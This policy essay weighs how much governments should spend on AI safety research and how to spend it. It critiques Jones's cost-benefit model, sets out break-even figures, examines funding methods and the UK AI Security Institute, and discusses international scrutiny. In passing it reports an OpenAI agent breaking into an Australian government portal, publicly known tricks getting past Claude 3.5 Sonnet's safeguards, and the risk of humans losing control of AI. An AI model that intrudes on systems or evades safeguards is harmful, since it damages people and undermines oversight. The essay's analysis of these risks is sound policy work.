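Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x on safety, V is the value of remaining life if extinction is avoided, and β discounts that value slightly because it lies in the future. Each extra dollar spent on safety reduces consumption and raises the chance of enjoying V. The best amount to spend is the one at which the satisfaction lost from the last dollar equals the expected gain.

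Spending lowers the risk according to the formula

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Spending can remove only a share φ of the initial risk δ₀. The factor e^(−αx) shrinks as spending x rises, quickly at first and then more slowly, at a rate set by α. Jones chooses α by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on reducing it.

| Input | Main case | Range in the simulations |
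|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without any spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Fraction of that share removed by a full year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In the main case, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones counts only benefits to people who are already alive.

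The best level of spending in the main case is 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones then changes one input at a time:

| Change from the main case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
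| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts, as large as today's | 29.5 | 0.56% |

More effective spending can mean a smaller budget, as the 80% case shows, because less money achieves most of the benefit.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs, which is the source of his main conclusion, and zero in 33.1%. The average rose to 18.4% when he counted one future generation, and to 20.7% when he let the initial risk go as high as 10%.

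### When the best amount is zero

The runs that end in zero combine a low risk with ineffective spending. Jones gives an approximate test for them, in which spending is worthwhile only if the product of three numbers is above 1. The first is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, which is 0.5 in the main case. The second is the number of years of spending, which is 10. The third is the value of the lives threatened by the removable risk, measured in years of consumption per person. The removable risk is 0.5%, and a typical American's remaining life, seen from ten years earlier, is worth about 120 years of consumption, so the third number is 0.6. The product is 3.

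If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero. The result is the same if the risk stays at 1% but spending a year's GDP removes a tenth as much of it. A mistake in the value of a life would matter just as much as a mistake in either of these inputs, but Jones's highest figure for it is only three times his lowest. Credible estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten or more, and nobody has measured how effective the spending is.

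The simple calculation supports spending even if the risk is only 0.1%. Avoiding that risk is worth $10,000 a person, or about 0.6% of GDP a year for twenty years, again assuming that the money removes the whole risk.

### An error in the cost

The model's results do not fit the simple calculation it is supposed to refine. In the main case, each person gives up 15.8% of income for ten years, or about $134,000 at today's GDP per person, to reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, and removing all of the risk would be worth about $100,000. The model therefore supports spending more to remove a third of the risk than the simple calculation would justify for removing all of it.

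The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones lets ten years of spending reduce the risk and measures the value of life in years of consumption, but his equation subtracts the satisfaction lost in only one of the ten years. Counting all ten has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. The product in his test falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best amount of spending in the main case becomes zero. In a rough recalculation over the same ranges, the best amount is above zero in about one run in six, compared with two in three in the paper.

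A simpler calculation leads to the same conclusion. Spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person, but in the main case it would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, a reduction worth $25,000 per person.

The argument still supports spending after the correction. Someone who accepts the surveyed researchers' median risk of 5%, and keeps Jones's other inputs, still gets a budget of 8.3% of GDP a year. Counting one future generation gives about 5% of GDP even if the risk is 1%. But a legislator cannot safely quote the figure "at least 1% of GDP in most scenarios", which is still in the abstract of the version that Jones published in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2025 collection.

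The corrected answer of zero also depends on the shape of the formula. In the main case, the first 1% of GDP lowers the risk by only about 0.0035 percentage points, and further spending is almost as effective per dollar. Returns on research usually fall faster than this. The first few billion dollars would go to the most promising people and questions, so they could easily achieve far more per dollar than the next few hundred billion. Because the formula gives both sums almost the same return per dollar, it is a poor guide to whether a small programme is worthwhile.

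### Working backwards from the cost

A break-even calculation uses the cost of a research programme to find how much good the programme would have to do to be worth the money. The decision-maker can then judge whether that much good is believable, without having to guess how effective the research is.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied the method to AI in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*. According to a summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), the question was whether such an investment could be justified across various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. An earlier report from October 2025 used similar reasoning. RAND says it explored what must be true for the benefits of preventing,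 mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs.

Take a national programme that costs $10 billion. At $10 million a life, it breaks even if it prevents 1,000 expected deaths. The United States has about 340 million people, so a 1% risk of extinction means 3.4 million expected American deaths, and the programme has to remove about one part in 3,400 of that risk. The same arithmetic works for larger sums:

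| Total cost | Expected American deaths it must prevent | Share of a 1% risk it must remove | Share of a 0.1% risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| $100 billion | 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| $310 billion (1% of GDP for one year) | 31,000 | 0.9% | 9% |
| $3.1 trillion (1% of GDP for ten years) | 310,000 | 9% | 91% |

Even if the risk is only 0.1%, spending $10 billion is justified if the research has at least a one in 300 chance of removing it. It would be hard to argue that a serious programme had a lower chance than that. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years is reasonable if the risk is 1% and research can remove about a tenth of it. If the risk is 0.1%, the research would have to remove nearly all of it to justify the same spending.

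A break-even calculation can also be based on accidents smaller than a catastrophe. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, Jackson (2026) argues that frequent smaller accidents may become a permanent feature of life with AI. He cites an earlier study in which he and David Frelinger used cyber incidents, industrial accidents and natural disasters as models for AI accidents, with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more. If such accidents would otherwise cost the country $20 billion a year for ten years, a $10 billion programme must prevent 5% of the damage to break even. If they would cost $2 billion a year, it must prevent half.

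The insurer Parametrix estimated that one faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 cost the largest American companies about $5.4 billion. Spending $10 billion on research would pay for itself if the research prevented two AI accidents of that size.

This case does not depend on any view about extinction, which makes it attractive to a sceptical legislature, but companies would pay to prevent many ordinary accidents without public funding. A fair calculation therefore counts only the accidents that the public programme prevents and companies would not have prevented themselves. Most of these would probably have harmed people outside those companies.

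Jackson's own argument also limits the case for funding the research. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that in complex systems with little slack, some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. If so, part of the money may do more good helping hospitals, banks and power companies recover quickly from them. Jackson favours this kind of resilience, which he says depends less on how developers build models than on how people deploy them.

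### Whether $10 million a life fits everyone dying

The value of a statistical life comes from small risks that threaten a few people at a time. Jones's calculation and the table above both apply it to extinction, a different sort of event, on the assumption that the same value holds.

The method treats a 1% chance that all 340 million Americans die as equal to the certain death of 3.4 million, because the expected number of deaths is the same. This is reasonable for someone who cares only about himself, since his own chance of dying is 1% either way. But most people also want their children to outlive them and their country to continue. They would probably pay more to prevent an event that leaves no survivors, so in this respect $10 million is more likely too low than too high.

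The size of the risk creates an error in the other direction, because the simple calculation can overstate what people would pay to avoid a large risk. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death need not be willing, or able, to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 chance. The calculation multiplies the small payment by a thousand without accounting for the money he needs to live on. Jones's model handles this better because each further dollar given up matters more as consumption falls. A person who has given up half his consumption feels the loss of another dollar four times as strongly as he would have at the start. At $10 billion, the problem doesn't arise, because the cost is about $30 a person.

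The figure is also American. Governments in poorer countries use lower values because their citizens have less to spend on safety, so the same argument would support smaller dollar budgets there.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley defend this way of valuing catastrophes in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*. Longtermists hold that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in today's decisions. One of their arguments implies that humanity should reduce the risk of extinction even if this demands extreme sacrifices from people alive now, so Shulman and Thornley think it should not guide democratic governments. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The break-even figures above support this conclusion for programmes costing billions of dollars,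 but for programmes costing trillions the case depends on how effective the spending is.

### What a dollar of research buys

Economists have estimated the returns to research since the 1950s, when Zvi Griliches began to publish on the subject, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* says the field still cannot answer basic questions about what research investment produces, for whom, how soon, and compared with what alternative. These gaps exist even for research in general, where people can at least count the resulting patents, medicines and crops.

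AI safety research is harder to assess because success means something does not happen. If the 2030s pass without a catastrophe, that alone will not show whether the research worked or the danger was never there. A funder can observe intermediate results, such as a test that reliably finds hidden behaviour in a model, but has to guess how much each one lowers the risk.

Because of this ignorance, Jones gives every value in a range the same chance, which builds in some optimism. When he draws the initial risk evenly from 0% to 2%, only one run in twenty has a risk below 0.1%, although many AI researchers would put the risk close to zero. When he draws effectiveness evenly from 0% to 99%, spending a year's GDP removes about half of the removable risk on average. Someone who thought 1%, 10% and 50% equally likely would start from a much lower average effectiveness and find far more often that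 the best amount to spend is zero. The proportion of runs that support spending therefore depends on the ranges Jones chose and is not the probability that spending is right.

The formula also assumes that more spending can only reduce the risk, but some safety research also helps developers build more capable systems. A programme that spent half its money on such research could reduce the risk by much less than the formula predicts for its budget, or even increase it.

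These considerations are a reason to fund several approaches at a moderate scale and see which ones produce results that outsiders can check, because the information would improve both this decision and the next. They don't justify assuming that safety research is worthless.

### How quickly the field could use the money

Federal spending on all research and development, including medicine, defence, energy and space, was about 0.61% of GDP in 2022, according to Clancy's *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*. An AI safety budget of 1% of GDP would be about two-thirds larger than that total.

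There are too few researchers to spend $310 billion on. Suppose each one costs $500,000 a year, including salary, computing power and support staff. Then $310 billion would employ 620,000 of them for a year. Olson's image of the whole field on one transatlantic flight implies a few hundred people. Even if the field is ten times that size, it would have to grow more than a hundredfold. On the same assumptions, a programme of $10 billion over five years would employ 4,000 people. That would still be a large expansion, but mathematicians, security engineers and computer scientists could retrain and fill many of the posts.

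When research funding grows faster than the number of researchers, much of the new money raises pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee concluded that a significant part of any increase in federal research spending goes into higher salaries. Better pay might attract talented people from capabilities research, which would be useful in itself, but twice the budget still buys less than twice the research. Some safety experiments need a great deal of computing power, which is easier to buy than expertise, but people still have to design them.

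These limits matter less for Jones's calculation than they seem to, because his percentage of GDP covers more than a research budget. Jones's possible ways to reduce the risk include slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research. Both could reduce a country's GDP without any spending on grants, just as the Covid losses were mostly sales that never took place. A country could lose 1% of GDP within a year by developing AI more slowly, but it could not spend that much on competent safety research in the same time.

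### From willingness to pay to a budget

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), an online post about Jones's paper, makes this leap in its title. "OOMs" are orders of magnitude, so the claim is that safety needs more than a thousand times its present funding.

Willingness to pay is an upper limit on spending. A patient might give everything he owns to save his life, but if a $20 course of antibiotics would cure him, he should spend $20. Similarly, if the best available safety programme costs $2 billion a year and more money would add little, $2 billion is the right amount even if the public would pay $300 billion.

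The $10 million figure is a maximum, and governments can prevent deaths for far less through some road improvements or vaccination campaigns. If a government can still save lives elsewhere for $2 million each, AI safety research should meet that standard too. A $10 billion programme would then have to prevent 5,000 expected deaths instead of 1,000. That means reducing a 1% risk by about one part in 680, which is still a modest requirement.

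Jones told Gilson that he could not say exactly what the right budget was, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His slides say that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, is straightforward to justify. Over ten years that would cost $1 trillion, and to break even it would have to remove about 3% of a 1% risk. Research might achieve that, but nobody could show it in advance, and there would be far too few people to do the work in the first few years.

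The evidence is much stronger for a national programme of a few billion dollars a year. Such a programme is worth its cost across a wide range of estimates of the risk, including some that worried researchers would consider too low, and the field could plausibly grow fast enough to use the money. The programme could expand if its early work produced methods that regulators and developers used, and if there were still good researchers whom its budget could not fund. If the state recovers the cost through a levy on developers, the levy could be the tax Jones suggests on GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models.

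## How to spend the money, and how such programmes fail

A government that funds AI safety research has to choose whose money to use and what to buy with it. Even the smaller choices, such as who supplies the computing credits, can determine whether the research is worth having.

### Taxpayers or developers

A levy on developers would apply the principle that whoever creates a risk should pay for it, and it could be small. Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion of operating expenses last year, according to *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (Collins, 2026). A 1% levy on that would raise $120 million, or about £90 million, which is more than the UK AI Security Institute spends in a year.

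Deciding what to tax is harder. A tax on advanced chips is easy to collect because few companies sell them, but universities and hospitals would pay it too. A tax on revenue would spare them, but it would miss developers that give their models away or have not yet sold anything. Under either tax, a reckless company would pay as much as a cautious one of the same size, so a levy would raise money but not replace safety rules.

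Governments could instead order companies to spend a fixed share of their own resources on safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligence, but it dissolved the team responsible within a year. A legal duty would be harder to drop than a promise, but the company would still choose the projects and decide what counted as safety.

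An industry that pays for research or regulation can gain influence over it. British gambling companies used to fund research on gambling harm through voluntary donations, and critics complained that the researchers depended on the industry's goodwill. In April 2025 the government replaced the donations with a compulsory levy, a fifth of which goes to research. American drug companies pay fees that cover much of the cost of reviewing new medicines, but the regulator negotiates those fees with the industry every five years before Congress renews them. The British levy is the better model for AI, because the companies pay but have no say in what the researchers study.

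Funding from general taxation can start at once, whereas a levy needs new legislation. It also does not tie the research budget to the size of the industry. A levy on AI revenue would bring in less if governments restrained AI development, which may be when they most wanted safety research. Most of the leading developers are also American, so a British levy could reach little beyond their sales in Britain. The sensible course is to start with taxes and recover the money through a levy once the law allows it, with the research budget fixed separately.

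### Grants, institutes, computing time and prizes

Research grants are the cheapest way to try many ideas at once. The institute's Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project from a total of £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, which is enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant. Academics who win grants normally publish, but they often have no access to the newest models. An ordinary grant can also take so long to award that the models in the proposal are out of date by the time the work starts.

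Fast grants are one answer to the delay. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, the Federation of American Scientists recommends two quick grant schemes that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) already runs. The federation reports that an earlier scheme of this kind had "transformative research results tied to more than 10% of projects". That is encouraging, but it would mean more with a comparable figure for ordinary grants.

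Unlike grant-holders, staff at a government institute can handle classified information about weapons, test a model that a company has not yet released, and brief a minister the same day. But the whole programme then depends on one leadership and one political master, and it fails if either goes wrong, whereas a bad grant wastes only its own funding.

Computing time is useful to researchers who already have ideas but can't afford the experiments. It is quick to buy and easy to measure, but also easy to misuse, because the same chips can train a more capable model. A university with a thousand chips still can't inspect the weights of a model that its developer keeps private.

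Prizes pay only for success, and they attract people a grant committee would never have heard of. But they need a clear test of success. Nobody could judge a prize for "an aligned model", because a model that behaves well in the judges' tests may behave badly elsewhere. A prize for detecting hidden behaviour could work, because the organisers can plant the behaviour themselves and know the right answer. Prizes also favour people who can afford to work unpaid until they win. The first award from Britain's new £15 million AI Challenge Prize will go to AI that solves health problems, so it will not test how well prizes work for safety research.

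The choice of funding method depends on how well the funder can describe what it wants. The Federation of American Scientists makes roughly this point when it recommends fast grants for fundamental questions and advance market commitments for clear technical milestones. In an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet. Most questions in AI safety are still fundamental, so grants and an institute should get most of the money for now.

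### Where the computing power would come from

When chips are scarce, giving safety researchers more of them leaves fewer for others. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this choice inside a single AI company and asks whether the extra computing power should come from customers or from capabilities research.

The company starts by using 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. If nothing changes, there is a 75% chance that humans lose control of it during that time. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as assumptions.

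The danger in any month is

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk from having a model of a given capability in use for a month, and k is the risk from each step up in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks by the same proportion. Each month the stock grows by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%))

where s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research. Half the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated computing power, because the company learns some things just by watching its models in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Raising s from 5% to 14.8%, nearly three times as much, speeds up learning by only about 36%.

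Taking the extra computing power from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capabilities research slows the AI's progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but also postpones the day when that research ends and frees its chips for customers. The better source therefore depends on how many of those chips customers could use. In the main case, it is better to take the extra from customers if they would end up with more than 63.5% of all computing power. Below that level, capabilities research should contribute too.

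Gan caps customers' losses at 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Within this limit, moving computing power from customers to safety research, with more moved early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule tested that also slows capabilities research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

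These large gains depend heavily on how productive the model assumes safety research to be. In the model, about eight months of work at the starting share halves all later danger. Gan did not measure that rate. The model reproduces a judgement by the AI Futures Project that stricter safety requirements would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which Gan interprets as the effect of a 12-month pause at the beginning. Someone who doubts that safety research works so well should expect much less from the extra computing power.

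The answer about who should give it up is also fragile. Gan cites 2026 accounts in which at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing did not go to serving paying customers. In the model, once capabilities research takes about 64%, it becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use every chip it frees. The model also assumes that a regulator can see what each chip is doing, that the company has no interests of its own, and that danger ends when the AI reaches its final level. None of these assumptions would hold for a real company, and Gan acknowledges that safety research is hard to tell apart from capabilities research.

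Two results are still useful to a funder. The first is that knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, which is a reason to spend sooner. The second is that, in the cases Gan tested, a funder loses little by fixing the safety share in advance, even when nobody yet knows how well safety research works. This second result does not hold if that research also advances capabilities.

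### Three questions for a grant

A funder can put three questions to each application.

1. Would a company pay for this anyway?
2. Can people outside the project check the result?
3. Would it speed up capabilities more than safety?

A project does not need perfect answers, but public money adds nothing if a company would pay for the project anyway. If nobody can check the result, the funder will not know whether to renew the grant.

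Britain, for example, is funding two new laboratories for fundamental AI research in stages. *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, promised AI that is cheaper, more reliable and easier to use. UKRI, the main public research funder, is giving each laboratory about £8 million at first, out of a possible £60 million for the two. It will release the rest only after an assessment in autumn 2026.

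The answer to the first question is mixed, because companies already spend heavily on making AI cheaper and easier to use, which customers want, but have less reason to pay for fundamental work on reliability. The second answer is fairly good, since the assessment comes before most of the money and academic researchers usually publish. The laboratories do badly on the third question because cheaper AI lets everyone, including the people training the next model, do more with the same chips. The laboratories may be an excellent investment in British science, but a legislature should not count their work as safety research.

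The other project is a study by the AI Security Institute of how well different models can hack. The institute compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anybody can download. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

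This comparison of open and closed models easily passes the tests for public funding. A company could have run it, but would have had an interest in the answer, since developers of closed models compete with open ones. Outsiders can check the results for open models by downloading them, though the results for closed models are harder to repeat. Measuring a model's hacking ability does little to improve it. Governments also need the study's estimate that, after a dangerous skill appears in a closed model, it may be only about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar skill.

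### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute is the best example of a public programme so far. It began as a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million, and took its new name that November, around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In his statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Loss of control remained part of that work, as Kyle also acknowledged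 that danger might come "from the models themselves". The institute's research areas still include alignment and whether models can evade human oversight.

The institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It has made more than £15 million available in grants and publishes some of its testing software. Companies let it examine models before release. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

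Its research also covers persuasion. In a study published in *Science*, its researchers and their colleagues had nearly 77,000 people talk to AI models about political issues. Extra training made some models up to about 50% more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The work is valuable, but it does less well on the third question, because a propagandist can learn from it which methods to use.

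Published figures for the AI Security Institute's budget should not simply be added together. The institute's website gives £66 million per financial year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that £240 million of the department's 2025 settlement was for the institute. That settlement covers three to four years, so most of the £240 million is probably the same money as the yearly £66 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million of new money on 24 October, and the Budget confirmed it four days later, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The Treasury did not say what period the money covers. Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's budget to about £106 million a year.

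The American counterpart is much smaller. The US Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An opinion column in Mint gives its budget as $10 million a year, against about $88 million for the British institute at recent exchange rates. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, so the $10 million figure is plausible, but only a rough guide to current spending.

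The US institute still produced useful work. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). That November it published a test showing that publicly known tricks could get past the safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its report on OpenAI's o1 appeared on 18 December, 13 days after the full model went on sale. The first customers therefore did not have the findings, though OpenAI may have seen them earlier.

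### Product work and relabelled work

Public money for safety research can end up improving products without anyone intending it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a consortium in which the government pays researchers while companies supply models, computing credits and engineers. In return, companies would get government-funded researchers "working on their deployment challenges", early access to the results, and full rights to use them commercially. Access to models may be worth a great deal, but companies would pay to solve their deployment problems without public funding.

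One aim of the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research, a public-private partnership, is to commercialise its results, according to The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*. Selling a good security tool is fine, but it is worrying when companies choose most of the research questions, when project reports list customers and patents but no reduction in danger, or when work with no buyer is the first to lose funding.

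Relabelling is easier, since nobody has to change the research. An official could honestly quote any of several figures for the NSF's spending, depending on which projects are counted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* sampled 100 grant summaries a year from the NSF's computing directorate for 2018 to 2022 and sorted the AI projects by purpose. It estimated that 10% to 15% of the money went mainly to "trustworthy AI", which included privacy and fairness, or about 18% if projects with trustworthy AI as a lesser aim were added. Robustness and safety came to about 6%. The NSF's dedicated programmes cost about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of the nearly $800 million spent on AI research across the agency.

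The analysts suggest asking every applicant for AI funding to explain how the project contributes to trustworthy AI, and telling reviewers to favour those that do. This would probably lead applicants to write about trustworthiness more than to research it. A better safeguard is to have outsiders classify a sample of funded projects each year, as the analysts did, and publish the results. If the share classed as safety research rises sharply while the researchers and their topics stay the same, existing work has probably been relabelled.

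The British package of October 2026 shows how a headline can have the same effect. Collins's report describes it as $800 million of AI security funding. The sums announced on 24 October were:

| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
| Detecting biological threats and developing treatments | 165 |
| Cyber defence and finding software flaws | 130 |
| AI Security Institute | 120 |
| Investment in British AI companies | 60 |
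| Buying AI research for health, care and security | 60 |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 |
| Research on AI and the economy | 23 |
| Chip design academy | 18 |
| AI Challenge Prize | 15 |

The institute gets about a fifth of the total. The biological and cyber programmes should help the country withstand attacks, including those that use AI, but they mostly apply AI and do not study whether it is safe. Most of the rest is industrial policy, though the Treasury listed security and industry under separate headings. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, puts AI security funding in the final Budget at more than £415 million, which is still more than three times what the institute receives.

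### Dependence on the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the new biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than the £165 million of public money in it. The Treasury presented the credits as a "vote of confidence" in Britain. The credits cost the companies less than their stated value, because each company values them at its own prices but pays only the cost of running the model. They also work only on the donor's systems, so researchers will build their tools around those systems and may have to pay full price once the credits run out.

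The conflict of interest is indirect, because the programme will not judge whether the donors' models are safe. But the same government would write any law about those models, and it hosts the institute that tests them. A minister may hesitate to restrict a company whose gift keeps a national laboratory running. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported that when the government renamed the institute in 2025, it also signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. Anthropic was already a possible supplier to the state while the institute was testing its models, and it has since become a donor.

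The institute itself depends on companies for access to their models. Kyle described its work as rooted in partnerships with the leading companies, and a company that disliked a report could be slower to share its next model. Such pressure is hard to see from outside, but signs of it might include reports that appear only after a model is on sale, company approval of the wording, or criticism that falls mostly on firms that gave no access. The study of open models was less exposed to this pressure because the institute needed nobody's permission to download them.

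Several of the institute's leaders previously worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Excluding such people would weaken the institute, because hardly anyone else knows how to test a frontier model, though some critics would call hiring them capture. The institute should publish its access agreements, bar staff from testing a recent employer's models, and pay for credits where it can. Industry approval does not prove capture either. In its Budget submission, TechUK asked for more money for the institute, perhaps because a respected public tester helps honest companies sell their products.

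### Pay and changes of government

Low government pay can also cost an institute its expertise. The institute has typically advertised technical jobs at between about £65,000 and £145,000, which is generous for the civil service, but leading AI companies can pay several times as much once shares are included. It has still hired well, helped by its mission and its access to unreleased models. Brookings wanted Congress to ensure that the American institute had "well-compensated" experts too. A funder should look at how long technical posts stay empty and how many experienced people leave for the companies they were testing. If both numbers rise, a larger budget will mostly go on equipment that the remaining staff don't have time to use.

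A new government can change a programme's mission without changing its budget. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered a review of everything done under it. The American AI Safety Institute was only temporary, and Brookings urged Congress to make it permanent by law. In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

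Britain's institute also moved in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government abolished its parent department and placed the institute in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. In *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025), the law firm Osborne Clarke had expected it to become an arm's-length body, separate from ministers. The UK government announced the move in *AI to power change at the heart of government*, together with a new AI Taskforce in the same office, whose job is to spread AI through public services and raise growth. The institute is now closer both to the people who make decisions and to those promoting the technology it tests.

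Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that he asked for assurances that the institute would keep its momentum. The extra £120 million three months later suggests that the new government does not want to weaken it. But the institute's independence depends on more than money. An institute with a mission set in law, several years of guaranteed funding and the right to publish without a minister's approval would be much harder to redirect, because the next government would have to change the law in public.

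## How to arrange international scrutiny

An AI catastrophe could kill people in every country, but a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, decide how much danger to accept. American voters can press their government to restrain OpenAI, but Australians can't, even though an OpenAI agent broke into one of their government's websites. Blomquist and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of international cooperation on AI safety to this gap between the countries that build frontier models and those that mainly use them.

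The companies and governments that make these decisions also judge their own work. A developer that finds a serious flaw may have to delay a product, so it has a reason to stop looking early. Even honest researchers tend to believe in a safety method they invented. Governments want tax revenue, military advantage and an industry ahead of its rivals, and Britain now runs its testing institute from the same office as a taskforce that promotes AI. Foreign reviewers have biases too, since a rival state might exaggerate a flaw to slow a competitor. Reviewers from several countries are therefore more credible than reviewers from any one country, because their biases differ.

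### Seeing the evidence and sharing in the decision

People in danger can ask to see the evidence about the danger and to have a say in whether it continues, but international law has often granted only the first request.

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government told the world nothing for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that may affect them, but gives them no vote on whether that country builds reactors. The International Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2010, in a dispute over a Uruguayan pulp mill on the river bordering Argentina. It held that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and consult before authorising the mill, but refused to order the mill's removal.

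Countries have a strong case for seeing the evidence because they can use it to protect themselves. Australia could not investigate the intrusion into its Medicare portal, or warn other agencies, until OpenAI told it almost three months later. A country that knows what a new model can do to computer networks has perhaps half a year to prepare its hospitals and banks before anyone can download a similar model. Giving countries that warning places little burden on the developer.

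A share in the decision is harder to arrange. The moral claim to one is serious, because information about a risk is little comfort to someone who can't refuse it, but no existing institution could satisfy that claim fairly. If each country had one vote, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would count as much as India. If votes were allocated by population, India and China would together hold more than a third. Many governments also do not represent their people. A majority that blocked a technology would also deny everyone else its medical benefits.

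A legislature can therefore let other countries examine the evidence now, without deciding who should have a vote. It will have to address voting if somebody proposes a worldwide halt to AI research, because every country would be expected to obey it.

### A shared review of published evidence

The least intrusive kind of scrutiny uses only what researchers and companies have already published. The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. AI now has two bodies that resemble it.

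The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to commission a report on the science of AI safety. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, with no more than two from any one country, who serve for three years as individuals and not as representatives of their governments. The panel does not cover military uses of AI.

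| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Its elected scientific leadership, mostly from government nominations | Scientists write the chapters, and governments approve the main summary line by line |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Britain chose the chair, Bengio, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers | The writers, after comments from the advisers |
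| UN panel | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them | The panel's members |

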